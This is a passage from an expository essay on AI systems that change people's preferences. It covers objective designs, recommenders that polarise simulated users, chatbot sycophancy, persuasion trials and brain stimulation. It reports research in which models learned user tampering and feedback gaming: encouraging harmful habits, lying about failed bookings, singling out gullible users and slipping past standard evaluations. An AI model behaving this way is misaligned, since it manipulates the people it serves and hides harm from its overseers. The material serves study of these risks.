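Making the AI short-sighted helps only in some cases. Suppose that altering the novelist loses the AI 3 points once and gains it 0.3 points on every later occasion. An AI that plans for five occasions leaves her alone, while one that plans for more than ten alters her. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be reversed: if the long-run average reward is higher after the change, a far-sighted enough AI will make it. But a short-sighted recommender uses clickbait, because clickbait gets a click now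 and loses trust only later. A far-sighted recommender may avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD to allow influence only when it is plainly good. A policy qualifies if it is at least as good as the AI doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The AI then picks a qualifying policy that cannot be improved by the standard of one set of preferences without becoming worse by the standard of another.

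Suppose that without the AI the novelist's life would score 0.5 by her present preferences and 0.4 by the altered ones, and that serving A would score 0 by the altered ones, because a woman who just wants to be finished hates revising. Serving B fails because it scores only 0.1 by her present preferences, below the 0.5 she would have without the AI. Serving A fails because its score of 0 by the altered preferences is below 0.4. Choosing between them at random also fails, because the AI would have to serve A at least two-thirds of the time to reach 0.5 by her present preferences, and the score by the altered ones would then be at most one-third. So the AI does nothing, because of preferences that she does not have and would acquire only if it altered her.

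ParetoUD can also be too permissive. If her life without the AI would score 0 by both sets of preferences, the rule allows the AI to alter her and serve B, because 0.1 is more than 0. The rule only protects people from ending up worse off than they would be without the AI, so it gives little protection to someone who would be badly off without it.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious AI or make contested judgements about which influence is acceptable. Their examples are tiny, and in them the designers know a person's preferences and how these change. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. This is a fair argument against a universal formula, but a weaker one against a tolerable system for one purpose. As they point out, people manage to help one another acceptably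 without a theory of changing selves.

### Taking away a motive and forbidding an act

Carroll and colleagues also observe that the same numbers can fit a different story that reverses one's judgement of the influence. The novelist's numbers could describe the perfectionist who has burned three manuscripts and begs the AI to make her less self-critical. None of the eight formulas has a term for whether she asked, and their model can represent her wishes about being influenced only through how she rates the results.

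A consent veto would add that term. It does not change the score, but limits the plans the AI may choose from:

*choose the plan with the highest score, among plans that alter her only if she has agreed*

A veto differs from removing an incentive because, if it worked, it would stop a harmful act whatever had caused it. An AI can do harm without any incentive to do so. In their work on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues give the example of an untrained system that behaves at random and might, with very small probability, manipulate someone perfectly. More realistically, a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating human writing. An AI may also have an incentive and never discover how to act on it.

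The path-specific AI picks the overnight revisions for the extra 0.02 and gives no weight to their effect on the novelist. A veto that covers foreseen side effects would require it to get her agreement first or give them up. Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective would block the revisions too, but it makes no exception for consent. An AI with that objective would also refuse the perfectionist, because she would have stayed as she was without the AI.

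Hibbard's design would probably help the perfectionist, since her present self would rate the altered future highly. But the AI would rely on a simulated interview, and she might learn of the change only afterwards. A veto requires the AI to ask the woman herself. It also rules out covert influence, because people cannot consent to influence they do not know about.

A veto alone leaves the influence incentive in place, since under a satisfaction goal the novelist's agreement is still worth 0.3 to the AI. Scoring by her original preferences removes that 0.3. The two measures therefore make up for only some of each other's gaps. Once a veto covers the overnight revisions, her agreement to them is worth 0.02 to the AI, which still gives it a small motive to persuade her.

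Designers could remove that motive as well by treating her willingness to agree as one of the delicate parts of her mind. But the AI would then gain nothing by asking her either, so the designers would need a separate rule that makes it ask, in words that someone else has chosen.

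## 2020 to 2026: what systems trained on people's reactions have done

Researchers first tested whether systems learn to act on an influence incentive by studying recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, articles or videos a person sees next. Many of these programs learn from clicks, and some use reinforcement learning, which allows a program to give up a click now for more clicks later. An experiment to see whether such a program radicalises real people would be hard to defend, so the first tests used simulated people.

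### Recommenders that reshape simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a recommender that offers a simulated user thirty political articles in a row and earns a point for every click. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user consists of three numbers, the chances of clicking on an article from each kind of source. The "strong left" user, for instance, starts with a chance of 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the other two kinds. The recommender is given only the number of articles of each kind it has offered and the number the user has clicked.

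Users in the simulation can change in only one way. Whenever a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the chance can't rise above 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research in which people who saw many posts from the other side became more partisan.

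Suppose the factor were always 1.2 (an invented figure). Thirty left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks from the strong-left user. But showing four right-wing articles first would raise the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing one from 0.4 to the ceiling, and the remaining 26 articles, all left-wing, could then get an average of 19.5 clicks.

The recommender learned this strategy by trial and error. With left-wing users, it tested their reactions for roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it got clicks by showing them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whom nothing in the simulation could polarise, mostly got centrist articles. The same phases appeared with users the recommender had not been trained on.

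Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. A recommender does it if it would have learned to recommend something else had its recommendations not affected preferences. By this test the recommender did change its users' preferences, although the researchers had built in the only change it could make. The experiment shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find a way to change users' preferences when one exists.

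Polarising users gained the recommender little. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude rule that offers random articles for the first third of the session and then stays with whichever source has done best. The rule earned similar rewards, yet the recommender learned the polarising strategy each time they retrained it. A company in this position could have avoided polarising its users with little loss of clicks, but it could not have detected the problem from its click figures.

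Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, gave their simulated users more room to change and measured how far their preferences moved. The simulation represents each user's preference, and each item the recommender can show, as a direction on a circle. Users tend to choose items close to their preference. Their preferences also drift towards whatever they expect to be easy to satisfy, a rule borrowed from an economic theory in which people partly choose their tastes. All users' preferences start near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees choose less erratically, so a recommender that moves people there can please them more reliably.

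The researchers trained a short-sighted recommender, which optimised only for the next choice, and a far-sighted one. They scored both against three sets of preferences: those that people had at each moment, which a satisfaction goal would use; people's initial preferences; and the preferences people would have developed if the recommendations had been random, as a stand-in for natural change. They then trained both kinds again with an objective that added up all three scores, which penalises a recommender for moving people away from their initial preferences or from those they would have developed under random recommendations.

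| Recommender | Score by preferences at the time | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty is a small model of the short-circuit. Its users were the most satisfied, but by their initial standards, what they got had slightly negative value. Making the recommender short-sighted reduced this effect but didn't remove it. The penalty worked much better, though it lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call that drop slight, but a company that depends on engagement would notice it.

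A real company cannot observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from records of past choices and to predict how a new recommender would shift them. The model correctly ranked the far-sighted recommenders with and without the penalty, but it overestimated the harmful one, scoring it at 1.28 by users' initial preferences when the true figure was −0.08. A company could use such a model to learn that one design is worse than another, but might not learn that the worse design leaves people worse off by their own original standards.

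Neither simulation gave the recommender a way to ask for consent or the users a way to refuse. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings are like this. Their figures therefore measure how much one kind of simulated user can change, not how much real people have changed.

### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

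A recommender can only choose among things that other people have made, but a language model can write something for a particular person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a language model to win approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had been given a thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

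| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as drinking or theft | Encourage it | Hears what they wanted to hear |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking | Believes something false, or gives up the plan |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Play down the harm | Is more likely to do it |
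| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion | Hears what they wanted to hear |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. In the therapy and politics settings, the model was rated after a single reply, so it had nothing to gain from changing what the user would want later. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour *feedback gaming*, in which a system exploits a flaw in how people give ratings, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the person. If a chatbot told the novelist that her first draft was ready for the printer, she might give it a thumbs-up while still wanting her novel to be good.

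The advice setting comes closer to the short-circuit. Simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience and then gave higher ratings, so training rewarded the model for changing what users did. The researchers concede that this setup is unrealistic, since few people feel much better within minutes of taking up smoking or gambling.

Most people in a therapy-like conversation would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to drink, so the researchers divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. Users whose background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot gave high ratings to such encouragement, while those described as independent preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were in the gullible group, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so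 even when the notes did not say outright that a user was gullible.

This makes the behaviour hard to catch. An inspector who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language generally showed little change after training, and none when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. The model still encouraged harmful habits, but its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. The other remedy was to use a second language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about tickets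 and learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, such as by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder for a traveller to notice than a lie about tickets, which she would discover at the airport, because she may go on thinking that staying at home was her own idea.

The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Written reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reaches its answer, so this does not prove that the model had a plan. But a developer reading the transcripts of a model that was harming users could find many expressions of concern for them.

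The researchers scripted the weaknesses that the model found in its users, which is a fair objection to the study. The 2 percent result therefore matters more than the others, since it requires only that a small minority of real people reward bad advice. The effect also appeared in models from another family, Gemma-2, including one with about three times as many parameters as the original. Conversations of up to ten steps did not make the behaviour much worse, although the researchers attributed this to unstable training. No real users took part. The nearest evidence from people that Williams and colleagues cite is a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the evaluators about factual and programming questions.

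### OpenAI withdraws an update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. A few days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI published an explanation on 2 May. The update had combined several changes that had each looked useful when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

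OpenAI's checks failed in a way that resembled what Williams and colleagues had found. Results on the usual tests looked good, and the people who tried the new model in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model based on the good results.

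This account is fairly credible because it is an admission of error from the organisation that knows most about the update. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the account does not isolate the effect of the ratings. It also covers only the model's behaviour and does not measure how a few days of flattery affected anyone's feelings or beliefs. As for consent, people who gave a thumbs-up were approving of a reply, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted an assistant that learned to please them.

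### What flattery does to people

In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments on the effects of flattering chatbots, with 1,604 participants in all. In one of them, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. A flattering chatbot made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. People also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

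The chatbot had changed what people believed about a quarrel and what they intended to do about it. Some of them may have been in the right, but the chatbot's support is no evidence of that, because a flattering chatbot supports whoever is talking to it. It also got higher ratings, and a system trained on such ratings would be rewarded for making people more stubborn. Agreeing to take part in the experiment did not mean agreeing to think worse of a friend. The experiment was too short to show whether the quarrels lasted longer as a result.

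Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects outside the laboratory. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so this is a company studying its own product. To protect privacy, language models did the reading. A small model discarded conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three questions:

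- Could the conversation give the user false beliefs?
- Did the user hand over moral judgements to the chatbot?
- Did the user hand over decisions or actions that depend on personal values?

More than 95 percent of the larger model's grades were within one level of the human graders' grades. The first filter kept almost 90 percent of the conversations that mattered.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Risk varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

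Besides the risk of harm, the researchers looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the chatbot had written. They found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations (roughly 720) and of regretted or unwanted actions in 0.018 percent (roughly 270). In some of these, the chatbot had confirmed people's suspicion that they were under surveillance, and they ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Other users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case in which someone's value judgements had changed, but they could have detected one only if the user had noticed it and said so in the same conversation.

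These figures are probably too low, as Sharma and colleagues argue, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to come back and say so. The grading also contained mistakes, and the researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

Most of the people concerned had consented in a limited sense, because they had asked the chatbot whether they were imagining things, whether a partner was manipulative, and exactly what to write. That consent covered much less than what followed. Someone who asks whether she is imagining things wants to know the truth, and she has not agreed to have a delusion confirmed. By the standards of medical consent, she also lacks the most important information, which is that the chatbot tends to agree with her.

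People's ratings did not reliably reveal the harm. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which people had actually adopted false beliefs. The share fell well below average only where the signs of harm often included regret, as with messages people wished they had not sent. Users therefore marked conversations down only for harm they had noticed, and rated those with unnoticed harm more favourably than average. This is a mild form, among real users, of the problem of approval after the change.

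The higher ratings do not prove that people prefer to be misled, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. The share of risky conversations rose during the year, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot, its users or the mix of people who leave ratings had changed.

Developers rarely train a model on raw ratings alone. They usually train a *preference model*, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select answers from larger and larger sets. Selecting from larger sets did not change the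 share of harmful answers much.

This result qualifies the one Williams and colleagues obtained with simulated users. A reward that included honesty and harmlessness did not make harmful answers more common, as raw approval had, which fits OpenAI's belief that its main reward signal had been restraining the flattery. But it did not make them less common either. The test could have missed a small effect in either direction, because it used artificial prompts and a grader that sometimes judged answers differently when there was no apparent difference between them.

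### Persuasion in a quarter of an hour

Flattery strengthens what a person already thinks, but an AI that needs someone's agreement may have to change their mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current systems do this. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a human or one of several leading language models. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

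| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople recruited at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for a £1,000 prize. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

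The AI's advantage seems to come from saying more. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

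An AI might engineer consent by searching for the exact conversation that would win a particular person over. The evidence that such tailoring works is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier work, including one study which found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and a large later one which found only small effects from personalisation. A large number of claims may be enough to persuade someone without any tailoring. A consent procedure could limit the length and pace of what an AI says, but somebody other than the listener would have to check whether it was true.

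The researchers had instructed these systems to persuade, so the results do not show that a system trained on people's reactions would take up persuasion by itself. The systems changed people's stated opinions and, in the donation experiment, what they did with small sums of money. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. The 48 percent figure is not the chance that an AI could talk the novelist into having her brain altered, because she would have far more at stake than someone changing a view on public policy in an online survey. The participants had agreed to take part in the study, but that does not mean they had agreed to have their opinions changed.

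Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated the proposals again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A new chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first, showed no lasting effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

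Because its effects fade, influence by words differs greatly from rewiring a brain. After the experiment, people went back to their friends, their newspapers and their own second thoughts, whereas an AI that could act directly on the novelist's brain might make her contentment permanent. But the follow-up measured the lasting effects of brief conversations, and someone who consults a chatbot every day may hear the next argument before the last one has worn off. Trials of longer use have so far looked mainly at well-being. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found any discernible long-term benefit to people's psychological and social health.

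## 2021 to 2026: which changes to a mind count as permitted

An AI that needs a person's consent can manipulate them into giving it, and a rule against every unrequested change to a brain would forbid conversation, which also changes brains. Since 2021, several researchers have therefore proposed judging a change to a mind by how it happens or by what the person can do afterward. Three cases show how their tests differ.

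- The novelist has severe depression. She asks an AI to find her a treatment, and the treatment works.
- Over two years of daily conversation, an AI persuades her that a demanding novel is not worth the trouble. Everything it tells her is true, but it never mentions that it is trying to change her mind.
- One morning an AI raises her mood a little by adjusting an implant that she has for another illness. Nobody asked her. She still wants to write a good novel.

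A consent veto permits the treatment and forbids the adjustment. Whether it permits the persuasion depends on whether talking to someone counts as altering her mind.

### Preferences about being changed

People have preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a racist instinct may wish to be rid of it, and someone who dislikes mushrooms may wish she enjoyed them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these *meta-preferences*. They add *preference-change preferences*, which concern how a preference is changed. A person might want to like mushrooms but not want to be hypnotised into liking them.

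A change can give someone the preferences she wanted and still be wrong because of how it happened. Franklin and colleagues draw here on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argued in 2011 that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because the person cannot correctly understand why she has the resulting preference. Colburn accepts learning and deliberate work on one's own character, but not manipulation or induced addiction.

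The treatment for depression passes if the novelist wants to be well and accepts the method. But a severely depressed person may believe she does not deserve to recover, and then her meta-preferences count against the treatment. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but they do not explain how to weigh the two. The persuasion fails Colburn's condition because the novelist would explain her new opinion by the arguments she heard, without knowing that the AI had chosen them to produce that opinion.

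Most people would probably object to having the implant adjusted, even if they enjoyed the result. A person who likes pleasant surprises might not object. In her case, this test would permit the adjustment because it fits her preferences, even though a consent veto would forbid it because nobody asked her. Someone also has to find out what she prefers, and an AI that gains by changing her has a reason to guess in its own favour.

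In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose asking users instead of guessing, a procedure they call *preference-change consent*. Before showing an item, a recommender would predict how the item would change the user's preferences and ask whether she was comfortable with that. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about content beforehand. In their view, designs based only on cause and effect, such as the path-specific objective, cannot distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A system that blocked every change would also prevent a person who wants to like mushrooms from coming to like them.

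The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that the recommender could first change what the user wants to become and then get her honest agreement to the other changes. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones, since passing a burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. However, they leave open how easily a system could change meta-preferences. The procedure also requires accurate predictions, and the model of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues was not always accurate, even for simulated users.

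### Being able to stop

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An AI that kept everyone's values as they are today would therefore fail her standard. She judges legitimacy by how far people determined the process of change themselves, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She does not judge it by whether the new values are better, because a change of values also changes the standard for answering that question. Legitimacy is similarly separate from quality in politics, where a government can come to power properly and then govern badly.

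In each of Ammann's examples, a person comes to love jazz. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing videos about it, and is obsessed a few weeks later. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate, and Finley's somewhere in between.

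The persuaded novelist is in Finley's position. She can end any conversation but has no reason to, because she does not know where the conversations are leading. The implant adjustment fails because she had no part in it. Giving her an off switch afterwards would not help much if her improved mood removed any wish to use it.

A course of tablets for depression clearly meets Ammann's criterion, because the patient asked for it and can stop. An irreversible operation that the patient asked for is harder to classify. One critic compared such changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous, and suggested that a person might reasonably commit to crossing. Ammann saw the appeal of this but kept her criterion, accepting that it will sometimes forbid good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. She has not yet tested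 it on parenting and education, where adults shape children who cannot direct the process.

Sharma and colleagues needed a working version of this distinction to grade conversations with Claude. Under their instructions, "genuine moral learning" does not count as a distortion of someone's values. It occurs when a user reflects on the chatbot's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it represents her own values, even if her position has changed. It also isn't a distortion if she drops a view based on a factual mistake after the chatbot corrects her.

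These instructions are sensible for grading one conversation, but a grader following them would also approve the novelist's change of opinion after two years of persuasion, because she has reflected on each argument and the new opinion feels like her own. A grader who reads the conversation can see which arguments the AI used, but not which ones it left out or why.

Such influence may last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which a persuasive chatbot pushed one group towards stricter moral judgements and another towards more lenient ones, while a third served as a control. Participants rated three times how immoral certain conduct was and how much punishment it deserved, and the shifts persisted. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions on policy mostly drifted back. Moral judgements may be more durable,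 but one experiment on each is too little to establish that.

### Keeping options open

People can feel in control without being in control. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, therefore do not want an AI's safety to depend on what people intend, because the AI can change their intentions. They want it to protect *agency*, which they define as having worthwhile goals to choose from in future and being able to achieve them. They give each goal a value, *f*, that reflects both how much it would add to the person's long-term well-being and whether she can reach it. Her agency is the total:

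*agency = f(goal 1) + f(goal 2) + f(goal 3) + ...*

The AI then picks the action with the best combined score for the person's expected approval and her agency afterwards. A plain total would let a large gain in one goal make up for the complete loss of another. To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues multiply the value of any goal that has declined by a penalty factor:

*agency score of an action = sum of U × f(goal after the action)*

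*U = 1 if the goal has kept or gained value, and U = ζ if it has lost value*

This formula does not do what they want. Suppose the demanding novel is worth 6 to the novelist and a light one is worth 2, for a total of 8. After two years of persuasion, the demanding novel is worth 0 because she will never write it, and the light one is worth 9. The lost goal contributes ζ × 0, which is 0 for any ζ, so the penalty disappears once the goal is completely lost, and her score rises from 8 to 9. Subtracting a fixed amount for each lost goal would come closer to their aim.

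Their simulations are better evidence for the idea. A simulated person chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. When the value of each action to the person drifted at random, the person kept using all four over 10,000 choices. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever action it considered best and slightly raised that action's value. Each nudge was 200 times weaker than the random drift, yet the person ended up choosing only one action. The random changes partly cancel out, whereas the nudges keep raising the value of the action that is already ahead.

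Basing the AI's advice on the person's starting values reduced the narrowing of options but did not prevent it. A hard limit on how far the AI could move any value preserved more choice, a result Mitelut and colleagues call trivial. The simulated person could not notice or resist the influence, so the experiment illustrates how options might disappear but does not estimate how fast real people would lose them.

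With the formula repaired, this test works best on slow persuasion. It counts the loss of the demanding novel as a harm even though every statement was true and the novelist is content. But it would count the same loss if a good friend talked her out of a hopeless project. The treatment for depression scores well because the illness had put many goals out of her reach, but it would score equally well if the AI forced it on her, since the formula has no term for her refusal. The adjustment of the implant also passes, provided that none of her goals loses value. Mitelut and colleagues suggest checking an AI's actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which might rule out forced treatment, but her protection would then come from a separate right rather than from the measure of agency.

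### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the assumption that AI will inevitably affect what people want, and try to set limits on how. Their AI pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being under five constraints:

- *Inner coherence.* The conflict among her immediate wants, her goals, her identity and her values stays within a set limit.
- *Reflective endorsement.* Looking back at the end of the period, she is not too dissatisfied with what happened.
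- *Bounded influence.* Her preferences stay fairly close to what they would have been under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity.* Factual errors that affect her preferences do not grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure the AI is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

Consent is not one of the five constraints, and adjusting the implant could satisfy them all. The adjustment gives the novelist no false beliefs, closes off no options and may leave her preferences unchanged. She may also endorse it when she looks back. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by her preferences at the end of the period, so a change that makes her approve of it meets that constraint, and only the other four could rule it out.

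Bounded influence is the one most likely to stop a large alteration. It compares the preferences that the person can be expected to have at each moment with those she would have under the baseline:

*gap at time t = distance between her expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline*

*sum of all the gaps ≤ B, and each gap ≤ δ*

Suppose that an AI moves the novelist's preferences by 0.5 on some scale in a single conversation, and that they stay there for 50 conversations in all. The gaps add up to 25. If the AI instead moves her preferences by 0.01 in each of the 50 conversations, they end up in the same place, but the gaps add up to only 12.75. A budget of 15 would block the sudden change and allow the slow persuasion. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap at any moment, however slowly the gap has grown. Setting δ below 0.5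 would stop both changes.

A successful treatment for depression may greatly change what someone wants within weeks. Measured against no treatment, it could break both limits. But Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary, and suggest that in education it might be a human tutor. If the baseline for depression is the care of a good psychiatrist, the AI's treatment uses little of the budget. Whether the treatment is permitted therefore depends on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing with no intervention works badly where a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and they say that designers must make such value judgements openly.

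### Electrodes for depression

Doctors already alter brains to improve mood. In *deep brain stimulation*, a surgeon places thin electrodes in the brain and connects them to a generator under the skin, and a clinician adjusts the current. The treatment is established for Parkinson's disease but still experimental for depression. Helen Mayberg and colleagues reported in 2005 that four of six patients whose depression had resisted other treatments were still much better after six months of stimulation.

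Controlled trials gave mixed results. Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) implanted electrodes in 90 people and left the current off in 30 of them for six months. In that time, 20 percent of those receiving current improved substantially, compared with 17 percent of those without it. About half of the participants had improved after two years, but by then everyone was receiving current, so there was no comparison group.

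Isidoor Bergfeld and colleagues (2016) first spent up to a year finding the best stimulation settings for 25 patients, 10 of whom responded. Sixteen patients then went through one period with the current on and one with it off, without knowing which was which. Their average score on a standard depression scale, where higher scores mean worse depression, was 13.6 with the current on and 23.1 with it off. This is good evidence that stimulation helps some people once doctors have found the right settings, though the group was small. In 2024 the device maker Abbott started a larger randomised trial, planned for about 100 people.

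Participants in these trials agree in advance that they will not know for some weeks or months whether anyone is stimulating their brains. Their consent is still valid because they knowingly accepted this uncertainty. The novelist with the adjusted implant is equally unaware of what is happening in her brain, but she never agreed to be kept uninformed.

Newer devices sense a brain signal and respond to it automatically. Katherine Scangos and colleagues (2021) treated one woman with severe depression using such a device. They identified a pattern of activity in her amygdala that accompanied her worst symptoms. When the implant detected the pattern, it sent a six-second burst of current to another region, where stimulation had relieved her symptoms in earlier tests. Her depression went into remission within months. Nobody asked her before each burst, and there could be hundreds in a day. But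 she had consented to the rule the device followed, her doctors had capped the daily dose, and she could have the device turned off.

That arrangement suggests how a consent veto could work for an AI that acts too often to ask each time. The person would agree beforehand to a narrow rule, and someone other than the AI would set the limits. Agreeing to "whatever keeps me happy" would be far too broad. It would also matter who could change the rule later, because an AI that could rewrite the rule would no longer be acting on what the person had agreed to.

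Brain signals may also help check what patients report. Sankaraleengam Alagapan and colleagues (2023) followed ten people who received stimulation for depression, nine of whom had responded after 24 weeks. A pattern in the recorded signals distinguished the ill state from stable recovery. Clinicians could use this pattern to tell a bad week from a relapse. It would be a poor goal for an AI, because the AI could produce the pattern without the patient recovering.

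Doctors do not treat a patient's request as sufficient reason to alter his mood. In *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins describe a man who had electrodes implanted in his brain for obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. When his doctors tried different voltages, his mood rose with the voltage until he felt overwhelmed by happiness. They settled on a moderate setting that relieved his symptoms. He later asked his psychiatrist to raise the voltage so he would feel a little happier, and the psychiatrist refused.

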